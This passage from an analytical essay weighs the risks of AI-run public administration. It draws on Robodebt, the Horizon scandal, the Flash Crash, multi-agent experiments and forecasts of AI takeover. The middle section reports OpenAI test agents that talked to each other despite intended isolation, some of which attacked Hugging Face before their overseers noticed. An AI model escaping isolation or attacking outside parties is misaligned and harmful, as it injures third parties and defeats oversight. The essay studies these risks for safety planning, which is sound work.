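Supporters of AI administration can fairly point out that most of the blame in these inquiries falls on people. Australian officials went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and the Post Office kept insisting that its data was accurate. A competent AI model with access to payslips would probably not have averaged the student's income, and an honest one might have told ministers plainly that the scheme had no legal basis. But the ministers who wanted savings would also choose the model and could replace one that kept raising legal objections.

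Redress for Post Office Horizon claimants took longer than many people expected. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams counted 314 claims from 2020 that were still unsettled in January 2025. By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million in total (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). The inquiry is also unfinished. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote that he still needed some months to complete the other five volumes of his report.

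Better records would have helped, since many witnesses were recalling events from years earlier without documents. An AI-run agency's logs would make it easier to find and repay everyone affected by a faulty rule, though repayment could not undo a broken marriage, a lost business or time in prison. Williams also recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes, because victims will not trust a scheme run by the organisation that wronged them. A government planning a handover to AI could set up such a body beforehand.

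### A market that fell and recovered in minutes

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

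Prices were already falling when a large investment fund began selling futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. it started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, called E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, took many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few people actually wanted to buy.

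At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover, but individual shares took longer. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at half the earlier price fell short of the 60% threshold and had to accept the loss.

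Unlike the welfare debts, this failure was obvious, because everyone in the market could see the prices. Its causes were harder to identify. The regulators' report, published almost five months later, didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulation that had contributed to the crash. So the people responsible for a system may need years to work out what happened, even if the system recovers within half an hour.

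An automatic pause is one of the few safeguards here that could still work after a full handover, because it acts faster than any human and doesn't depend on the judgment of the traders it interrupts. The welfare agency could similarly pause all further refusals if the share of claims refused in an hour reached twice the usual level, until a caseworker had read some of them.

Such a pause would catch a sudden fault, but it probably wouldn't have caught Robodebt, because the government had hoped for a large number of debts. A pause also works only if the system can do better after it restarts. During those five seconds, some traders had time to decide that the price was too low. If every trader had used the same model and it had produced sell orders, five seconds would have changed very little.

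Stopping a system can also cause harm. After the crash, US regulators introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 of these halts, in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth. Few people suffer if a market closes for five seconds, but a claimant who needs money for rent cannot wait long for a benefits agency to restart.

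### What groups of AI agents have done so far

So far the precedents have involved software that followed fixed rules or scored cases. An AI-run administration would contain many AI agents that read one another's work and adapt to it. Researchers have recently begun to study how such groups behave.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had AI agents play a naming game in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Whole groups settled on one name, even though the agents could remember only their own recent rounds and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

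More worryingly, repeated interaction often led groups to favour particular names even when the same model, tested alone, had shown no preference between them. When the researchers added enough agents that always used a different name, the rest of the group switched to it, although the number needed varied widely between models.

So testing a single copy of the model may not be enough for the welfare agency. Suppose the law allows two readings of "unable to work", and one copy chooses each reading about half the time. If hundreds of copies consult each other's past decisions, the whole agency might drift towards the stricter reading without anyone choosing it. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. The game rewarded agents only for matching, whereas a benefits model would also have the law and the claimant's file to guide it.

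Trading involves more conflict, because buyers and sellers want different things. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which 100 AI customers dealt with 300 AI businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms. Customers described what they wanted, businesses made offers, and the researchers measured how much value the customers got. With ideal search results, the top models came close to the best possible outcome, but performance fell sharply as the market grew.

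All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A real market with this flaw would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of cooking well. The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate customers. Some models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Results like these go out of date quickly, and AI companies have since replaced all the leading models in the test. The market was also artificial, with no long-standing reputations and no customers coming back to complain about a bad restaurant.

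An earlier experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), tested whether AI agents could govern a shared resource. Five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they discussed how much to catch, and the fish left after the catch doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons. The agents could therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they took 12 tons each (an illustrative figure), 40 tons would remain and grow to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 tons would remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons needed for a third catch of the same size.

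Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the lake, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other made cooperation much more likely. Today's models might do considerably better, so the failure rate is weak evidence about 2026. The communication result is more useful because it shows that letting agents talk can be beneficial as well as dangerous.

Nobody had to stop real harm in any of these experiments, and the researchers simply ended the run. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had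 meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the tests.

The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The incident is a poor example of a working safeguard because the attack had slowed days before the company running the agents knew about it.

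The investigation is also a small test of whether people can review what a large group of agents has done. About 1,200 agents produced so much material over a few days that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A ministry with far more agents would therefore need to decide in advance which records a human will read.

### Were these ordinary engineering mistakes?

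The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial first published by Bloomberg, attributes the year's incidents less to mysterious new abilities than to flaws in engineering and oversight. It says companies can reduce these flaws with known security practices, such as stronger isolation and constant monitoring. It also notes that experts disagree about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and it calls for prudence, with outside audits and better reporting of incidents.

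The Hugging Face incident supports much of this view. OpenAI tried to isolate the agents and failed, and better isolation might have prevented the incident. Explaining the number of agents or messages doesn't require a new theory of AI. The view also fits the older cases, since averaging a year's income is a basic mistake and accounting software has always had bugs.

But ordinary mistakes did enormous harm in those cases, and they could often have been fixed years earlier. Knowing how to prevent a failure helps only if the people in charge look for it and are willing to fix it. Isolating agents from one another also works better in a test than in a government, because agents that run a country's benefits, taxes and courts would need to exchange files all day. A ministry would instead have to notice when their ordinary cooperation had turned into something it didn't want, which is harder than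 keeping them apart.

The editorial is most convincing when it argues that this year's incidents do not prove a catastrophe is coming. The older cases do not prove it either. None of them came anywhere near the harm of a famine or a major war, and in every one the surrounding society carried on. That is some evidence against the worst forecasts, but it is limited because people still ran those societies and could bring lawsuits, cancel trades and investigate what had happened.

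These cases are also a biased sample. All of them became famous because someone eventually found the harm and could prove it. A formula that wrongly denied small payments to people who never complained would not appear here. Neither would the thousands of routine automated systems that have worked well enough that nobody held an inquiry into them. These precedents are therefore better for learning how failures spread and end than for estimating how often they happen.

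| Lesson from the precedents | What carries over to an AI-run system | What may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The people harmed often noticed early | Claimants could still recognise a wrong refusal | Experienced staff who could confirm a pattern may have left |
| Courts forced or confirmed the change in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands | Human judges could still overrule a faulty agency | Courts that rely on the agency's model may repeat its mistakes |
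| An automatic pause helped end the Flash Crash | Software can stop a sudden fault without waiting for a person | Slow errors may not trigger it, and essential services cannot stop for long |
| Governments and exchanges reversed some losses | Full records would make it easier to find everyone affected | Repayment needs somebody able to judge claims, and cannot restore lost years |
| Groups of agents can behave differently from one agent alone | Tests need to include many agents working together | Failure rates from simple games and older models |
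| OpenAI had meant to keep apart the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Better isolation and monitoring would make tests safer | Agents that run public services need to communicate |

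## Setting a base rate when no past case matches

To estimate how likely something is to go wrong, forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. They calculate the share of those cases that ended badly, called the base rate, and then adjust it for whatever makes the new case different.

Suppose the welfare director wants to know whether a new computer system will be ready in a year, and her engineers have a convincing plan for finishing in eleven months. If 30 of the government's last 40 projects of this size finished late (these figures are made up), she would do better to start from a 75% chance of delay and then ask whether her engineers are unusually good. Psychologists call this the outside view, and they call reasoning from the details of the plan the inside view.

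In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff bases the main case for this method on research on judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, when people apply the inside and outside views with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. People are also poor at judging chances close to zero, and counting past cases at least gives them an estimate of roughly the right size.

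This record comes from problems where forecasters could later check whether they were right. No such record exists for societies run by AI, so the forecaster has to widen the reference class until it includes something that has already happened.

### Six classes for a catastrophe caused by AI

Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. He estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction. He also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans it would come to control, which he calls takeover. The essay won a second prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, as Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Freitas-Groff calls the work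 rough and non-academic.

He used six reference classes. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years, with the range of the individual estimates in brackets.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Other threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | no estimate |
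| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% (5% to 50%) |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6% to 6.3%) | 14% (1.3% to 18%) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 31% (34% to 69%) |
| Defective products | 2.3% (almost 0 to 59%) | no estimate |

Some of these figures are proxies. The product row covers serious defects in products such as cars and medicines, and the 14% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world. At least one entry must also be wrong, because numbers between 34% and 69% cannot average 31%.

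The species row shows how much judgment goes into a base rate, even when the fossil evidence stays the same. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, which is alarming if AI would affect us as we affected those animals. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. The average across all 450 or so species of primate is about 0.1%.

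He suspects that the estimate in the row for other threats is too low for AI, because it is hard to kill every last person by accident and an AI system could do it on purpose. However, scientists have at least checked that a big enough asteroid could threaten mass extinction, and the evidence about AI is more speculative. The row for existing AI systems is the weakest guide to extinction risk, because he found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone, and none of the curves he fitted to them passed a statistical test.

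To combine the classes, he started with equal weights, reduced them where two estimates largely repeated each other, and sometimes adjusted the result using his own judgment. The species class got the most weight, followed by the other threats to survival. The remaining classes got much less.

He then averaged in two ways. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root, is about 0.1%. For extinction, his ordinary average was about 4% and his geometric mean about 0.03%, so the choice of average changed the answer more than a hundredfold. The ordinary average is easier to defend if exactly one class is the right guide and each class is weighted by the probability that it is the right one, since the rules of probability then require it.

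A prior is the probability someone holds before weighing more detailed evidence. Freitas-Groff's priors vary with how the classes are read and combined. His priors on human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His priors on AI control of human resources run from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%.

The second range is higher mainly because history contains many events that resemble a takeover but no human extinctions. For example, humans use about half of the world's land, corporations own about half of its assets, and some inventions have transformed the world. In existing forecasts of automation, machines would also do a large part of the work that people do now.

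The two ranges also measure different things: the extinction range gives probabilities, while the control range mostly gives shares. A 20% chance that AI takes everything and a certainty that it ends up running a fifth of the economy would both count as 20% control, although the first is far more frightening. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explains that his 5% to 60% leaves room for human autonomy, because people might still decide what AI does with the resources. He guesses, in "rough, nebulous terms", that AI will erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future.

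The range for control is more relevant to judging an AI-run social system than the range for extinction. But it doesn't distinguish between a welfare agency that could take its work back from the AI tomorrow and one that never could.

### The same sum with different classes

A count of zero disasters in the past doesn't mean that the chance of one is zero, so Freitas-Groff needs a way to turn "never so far" into a number. For inventions he uses a standard starting assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which treats every possible rate of disaster as open but leans towards the extremes, near 0% and near 100%. If k of n past cases ended badly, the estimate for the next case is

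(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The effect is to add one imaginary case to the record, half of it bad and half of it good.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two classes that suit the formula. One is the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed humanity. The other is the dozen or so times a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that, he says, wiped out its predecessor.

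| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Sum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions, counted one by one | 100 | 0 | 0.5/101 | about 0.5% |
| The same inventions, grouped into ten kinds | 10 | 0 | 0.5/11 | about 4.5% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 12.5/13 | about 96% |

The first two rows can describe the same history, depending on whether a better rifle counts as a new risk to humanity or a repeat of the risk from the first rifle. The two ways of counting give estimates that differ by a factor of nine. Freitas-Groff counted both ways, and his estimates for the ten years after an invention, 0.5% and 4.5%, are almost the same as those in the table.

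A short record without disasters is also consistent with a high rate of disaster. If each kind of invention had a 37% chance of causing disaster, ten kinds in a row would still turn out harmless about 1% of the time. With a hundred kinds, a rate of only 4.5% would give the same 1% chance of a clean record.

The choice of class affects the estimate far more than extra data within a class or a different prior would. Doubling the number of harmless inventions to 200 lowers the estimate from 0.5% to 0.25%. Using a prior that treats every rate as equally likely raises the original 0.5% to about 1%, and lowers the estimate for successor species to about 93%. Switching from inventions to successor species multiplies the estimate by almost 200.

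Mixing the two classes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone gives 90% of the weight to the inventions and 10% to the species. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 96%, or about 10.1%. Finding another 900 harmless inventions would lower it only to 9.7%, because almost all of it comes from the 10% weight on the species, which isn't based on a count of anything.

### Reasons to prefer one class to another

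People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", and Alexander repeats their advice to avoid it. Freitas-Groff is less pessimistic. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his exercise, only the fate of the large animals gives a chance of extinction well above a half. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people use the outside view to shut down discussion, and Freitas-Groff replies that a base rate should be the starting point for one.

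The first check is whether the cases happened as described, and Alexander's class of successor species does poorly on it. When a commenter on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested a similar class, Freitas-Groff replied that of about 18 species in the genus Homo, perhaps one had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. Climate change seems to have ended most of the others, and he does not count a species that interbred with a larger population as extinct in the relevant sense. One case in 18 gives 1.5/19, or about 8%, compared with 96% from Alexander's count. Freitas-Groff thought the evidence was too unclear to use even the 8% figure. Alexander had offered the class mainly to show how easy it is to find one that points the other way.

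Some reference classes could never have contained the outcome being forecast. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse AI*, takes comfort from the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions", but that rate had to be zero however dangerous the past was. The record of inventions has the same weakness when extinction is the outcome.

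Smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, so we can estimate how often they happen. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post from the blog Bounded Regret, estimates that catastrophes killing 10% of the population have happened about once every 500 years. This rate is based on past events, but it combines wars, plagues and famines, and we can't use it to estimate how much a handover to AI would add to the risk.

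A good reference class also shares the cause of the harm being forecast. Printing presses and steam engines changed the world without making decisions, which is a reason to give them less weight when the worry is what a decision-maker might do. Early humans did make decisions, and Freitas-Groff reports that 62% to 80% of large animal species died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. If the speed of arrival explains the difference, early humans are a worse guide to a slow handover to AI than to a sudden one.

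Finally, the forecaster should fix the boundaries of the class before looking at the outcomes. In a made-up example, the welfare director finds 40 automated benefit schemes, of which 3 did serious harm. The formula gives 3.5/41, or 8.5%. Only 6 of the 40 issued decisions without a human signature, and 2 of those did serious harm, which gives 2.5/7, or 36%. The narrower class resembles her plan more closely, but one more harmless scheme would lower its estimate to 31%, while barely changing the estimate for the broad class. She could report a range from 8.5% to 36% and say which cases each end depends on. She shouldn't decide that signatures don't matter after seeing both estimates.

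If she counts only irreversible schemes, she has no cases. The formula then gives 0.5/1, or 50%, which is just the prior she started with.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as no one had any real idea at the start what changes printing or fossil fuels would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys us, and he advised going ahead with AI.

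Cowen's points support one another, and together they make a better case than "nobody knows, so relax".

Cowen argues that long chains of reasoning about radical technologies have a poor record, so they should not move anyone far from their starting point. They also tend to be pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a society that adapts. The natural starting point is earlier technology, which has done a great deal of harm and much more good. Cowen grants that printing helped spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but says that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He adds that refusing AI would not restore stability, because other upheavals are coming anyway and China might take the lead. AI could also help against other threats to human survival. He still wants people to work on making AI do what humans intend, and has funded some of that work.

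In this version, ignorance weakens the arguments for expecting disaster but is not evidence that AI is safe. The reassurance comes from the good record of technology.

The history is less one-sided than Cowen suggests. As UnHerd recounts, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in the early 1930s, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned the US president that Germany could use uranium to build atomic bombs. So at least one person saw a specific danger of a radical technology years in advance, without needing to foresee the rest of the nuclear age.

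Cowen could reply that an outsider in 1933 had no good way of knowing that Szilard was right and Rutherford, a far more famous scientist, was wrong. That would support a weaker version of Cowen's claim, that somebody may foresee the danger but the rest of us can't tell who.

If destroying things is easier than creating them, as Cowen says, then disasters are easier to describe and also easier to bring about, so his point is also a reason for gloom. His starting point depends on grouping AI with printing and fire, and AI that makes decisions may not belong in that group. He is right that refusing AI has dangers of its own, but a government can adopt AI partially, such as by letting it handle one district's claims.

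In the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. That is fair, but people who think the chance is tiny also need to make a case.

### Alexander's three readings

Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He tried three versions of the argument and said he had trouble finding a strong one.

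On the first reading, the argument is that things that could kill humanity almost never do, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate near zero. Alexander replies by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We have no base rate for that, but we would still worry. He then uses the inventions and the successor species as reference classes to show that a base rate for AI could be almost anything. His reply works against anyone who treats the low figure as obvious, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong, and the successor species are a much weaker reference class than the inventions. The first reading is also the closest to Cowen's real case, which would need an argument that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

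On the second reading, extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1%. Alexander points out that the aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion, and that inventing more such stories does not make the ship any safer. The stories are neither equally specific nor equally likely. This objection is sound, and it applies to Cowen's claim that all the possibilities are distant, because a hundred distant possibilities can include thirty that end badly.

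The third reading is that a danger nobody has proven has zero probability. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied whether it did. He is right that this is a mistake, but Cowen doesn't make it in this form, because he calls extinction a distant possibility. Alexander's better complaint is that "distant" could mean 1% or 33%, and 33% was his own estimate.

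None of the three readings covers Cowen's claim that there is no quiet option. That claim is about what to do, and it could be true even if Alexander's 33% were right.

### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander ends by proposing that someone who has never heard the words "bloxor" or "greeblic" should put the chance that bloxors are greeblic at 50%. He argues that anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on more than uncertainty.

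Giving "bloxors are greeblic" a 50% probability is reasonable while the words are meaningless, because nothing favours "greeblic" over "not greeblic". It may no longer be reasonable once we know something about what the words mean. If greeblic is a colour, and bloxors come in exactly one of 100 colours, someone who knows nothing else should say 1%. Giving 50% to each colour would make the probabilities add up to 5,000%.

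Philosophers call the underlying rule the principle of indifference. It gives each possibility the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, so the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. The welfare director could divide hers in at least three ways.

| How she divides the possibilities | Chance of serious harm at equal odds |
|---|---|
| Serious harm, or no serious harm | 1/2 = 50% |
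| One kind of serious harm, and 99 harmless outcomes | 1/100 = 1% |
| 99 kinds of serious harm, and one harmless outcome | 99/100 = 99% |

She has learned nothing between the first row and the last. Alexander raised the same objection to the hundred futures, and it also applies to his two.

Choosing a natural scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the director knows only that the model will wrongly refuse between 1% and 15% of claims. If every rate in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the rate is above 8%. Her deputy has the same information but thinks in terms of the number of claims per wrong refusal, which is between 6.7 and 100. If every number in that range is equally likely, a rate above 8% means a number below 12.5, and the chance of that is (12.5 − 6.7)/(100 − 6.7), or about 6%.

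Alexander has a good defence, because he never used 50% for AI and his 33% came from thinking about the subject. His rule works as a challenge to anyone who gets a low number from pure uncertainty, but not as a way to get a high one.

So ignorance alone supports neither reassurance nor a high estimate. To dismiss a danger, people need evidence that it is improbable. Anders Sandberg, who studies threats to human survival, writes in a post on the capability caution principle that "uncertainty alone does not help". People also need evidence to call a disaster likely, such as a class that passes the checks above or an account of how the harm would come about. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the lower its probability must be before we can ignore it, so even the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range for extinction may not be low enough.

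This limits how much premise 2 can support the argument for caution. If evidence constrains forecasts only weakly, a wide range of estimates remains plausible, and neither supporters of caution nor their opponents can simply assume the end of the range that favors their side.

### Evidence from under other conditions

Even a good count of past cases can mislead when someone changes the conditions behind it. In *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article of the same name that reassured readers about nuclear chain reactions. French physicists had split atoms in a large mass of uranium under water. The neutrons released moved too fast to split many more atoms, and the reaction died away. The physicists warned that this result might hold only for their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

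Two years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a reactor that sustained a chain reaction. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, it contained about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide and 45,000 blocks of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. Bomb designers instead used material in which fast neutrons also split atoms. The French result was correct, but it stopped being reassuring once engineers had a reason to get around it.

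Sandberg concludes that solid evidence from known conditions can reassure people about new ones if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly beyond them. A claim that something is impossible must also be relevant to the danger. For example, he notes that AI could be dangerous even if it never stops making things up, because people make things up too and can still be dangerous.

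Most of the reference classes in this section involve systems in which people could step in. Regulators recall defective cars because someone outside the car notices the defect, and governments control a large share of resources but depend on citizens to staff them. An agency at the third degree of delegation would deliberately remove people's ability to step in, so a low base rate from any of these classes might not apply to it.

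The frightening evidence has the same weakness. Large animals had no part in deciding what humans would be like or when they would arrive, whereas people are still designing AI and can decide how much to hand over to it. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason the species class might overstate the danger.

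## Listing harms that nobody has yet seen

The welfare director can count past cases only for harms that have already happened. To allow for others, she has to list what else could go wrong, and her forecast will leave out any harm she doesn't list. Suppose she lists six harms, such as fraud and data leaks, and asks experts how likely each one is. Their uncertainty could make her total too high or too low, but if she has missed a seventh harm, the total will be too low even if all six estimates are right.

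In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard such gaps as the central obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors can recognise liver damage and know what it leads to. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count side effects, and nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI.

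A list is also of little use without estimates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that people need both scenarios, which trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is. They find that most work on AI does one without the other. Developers publish scores for what their models can do, but these measure a source of danger and don't show who gets hurt. Published scenarios usually cover one field, such as cyberattacks, and seldom trace the steps as far as the harm.

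### Observed, imagined and not yet imagined

Carpenter and colleagues sort harmful events into three sets: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They call the last set *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows". An event leaves this set when someone imagines it or when it happens. Given unlimited time, people would learn of all these events from history, so the point of imagining them is to learn of them sooner.

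The scheme assumes that nobody forgets a recorded event and that decision-makers know about it. Real institutions are less reliable. Robodebt showed that a harm can happen many times and still be missing from the list decision-makers use.

Anyone who relies only on observed events risks treating the worst event so far as the worst that can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem. Future harms can exceed past ones even if their causes stay the same. Suppose the agency has records for twenty years, and the same causes continue for another twenty with no trend. The worst of the forty years is equally likely to fall in either half, so there is a 50% chance that the next twenty years will include one worse than any on record. A handover to AI would also change the causes. This supports premise 3 of the argument for caution, that past harms set no upper limit, although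 the new worst year might be only slightly worse than the old one.

### One team writes and another sets the price

Carpenter and colleagues propose filling in the imagined set by having one group write detailed disaster stories and a separate group estimate their frequency and cost. They borrow the idea from an exercise that US insurers carry out under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In one story from that exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium on a light wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' injuries. No such attack has happened, but the details let each insurer check which of its customers would be downwind.

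For AI, the loop would run as follows:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a story about one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, people experienced in pricing insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for harms that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined harms, publishes them with the story, and starts on another story.

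The agency stops when a further round would cost more than it is worth. It can start again if new dangers seem likely.

The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for estimating the size of losses, but not their frequency. Insurers were asked mainly for losses, which they can work out from their own policies. They have no similar source for the frequency of something that has never happened.

Carpenter and colleagues also want stories in which at least one person or machine could have prevented the disaster by acting differently. Officials can then use the stories to plan prevention as well as to estimate the damage.

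### A benefits model that drifts for two years

The welfare director's writers might produce the following story, in which all the figures are made up.

The agency hands its 50,000 monthly claims to an AI model that at first wrongly refuses 2% of them, half the caseworkers' rate. Every month the supplier retrains the model on its recent decisions and counts a refusal as correct if nobody appealed. But many of the people it wrongly refuses are too ill to appeal, so the model learns to refuse more people like them. The share of claims wrongly refused rises by half a percentage point a month, reaching 14% after two years. A hospital charity then notices that patients with a condition that used to qualify no longer get the benefit. The agency restores the old version and takes six months to find and repay everyone.

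The drift causes 250 extra wrong refusals in the first month, 500 in the second, and so on up to 6,000 in the twenty-fourth, for a total of 75,000. Someone refused in month m waits 30 − m months for the money. Adding up 250 × m × (30 − m) for months 1 to 24 gives 1,025,000 months of missed benefit. This measure leaves out evictions, illness and deaths, which the underwriters would have to price separately.

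| Stage | What could stop the drift | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Leaving out refusals that nobody has checked | A supplier that accepts slower updates |
| Each new version | Testing it on old claims that caseworkers have already settled | A fixed set of cases kept away from the supplier |
| Daily decisions | Having caseworkers decide 500 random claims a month from scratch | Staff who still know how |
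| Appeals | Warning the agency when several appeals succeed for the same reason | A tribunal that doesn't rely on the same model |
| Discovery | Going back to the original version | A stored copy that still works |

An automatic pause would miss a drift this gradual, but the monthly sample would probably catch it. When 2% of claims are wrongly refused, caseworkers should find about 10 errors in 500 files, and rarely more than 16. By the sixth month they should find about 25. At twenty minutes a file, one reviewer would need a little over a month of working time to check each sample. If the agency stopped the drift after six months and again took six months to repay people, claimants would go without 40,250 months of benefit, about 4% of the original loss.

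To estimate the frequency, the underwriters could break the story into steps. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that the supplier retrains the model in this way during a five-year contract, a 50% chance that the agency's checks then fail, and, if they do, a 50% chance that no outsider forces a stop for two years. Multiplying these gives 10% over five years, or about 2% a year.

### Turning the story into a yearly loss

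Carpenter and colleagues combine frequency and cost in a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, then the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ a year, and a recent one doesn't change the chance of another. Each loss comes from the same distribution, with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The total loss per year has mean λξ and variance λ(σ² + ξ²).

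For the drift, λ is 0.02 and ξ is 1,025,000, so the expected loss is 20,500 months of benefit a year. If every drift causes the same loss, σ is zero and the standard deviation is about 145,000 months. Most years have no loss from drift, and an occasional year has a huge one. The model's ordinary mistakes are 1,000 wrong refusals a month. Each loses a claimant four months of benefit on average, which adds up to 48,000 months a year, with a standard deviation of only about 430 if the mistakes are independent. The drift therefore adds less to the average yearly loss than ordinary mistakes do, but accounts for almost all the uncertainty about a given year's loss.

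The method is designed for sudden shocks, and Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave slow, continuous changes in risk out of the estimate. The drift in the story fits the method only because two years of it count as one event. The method would be much harder to apply to a decline with no clear beginning or end, like the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### How much better is the estimate?

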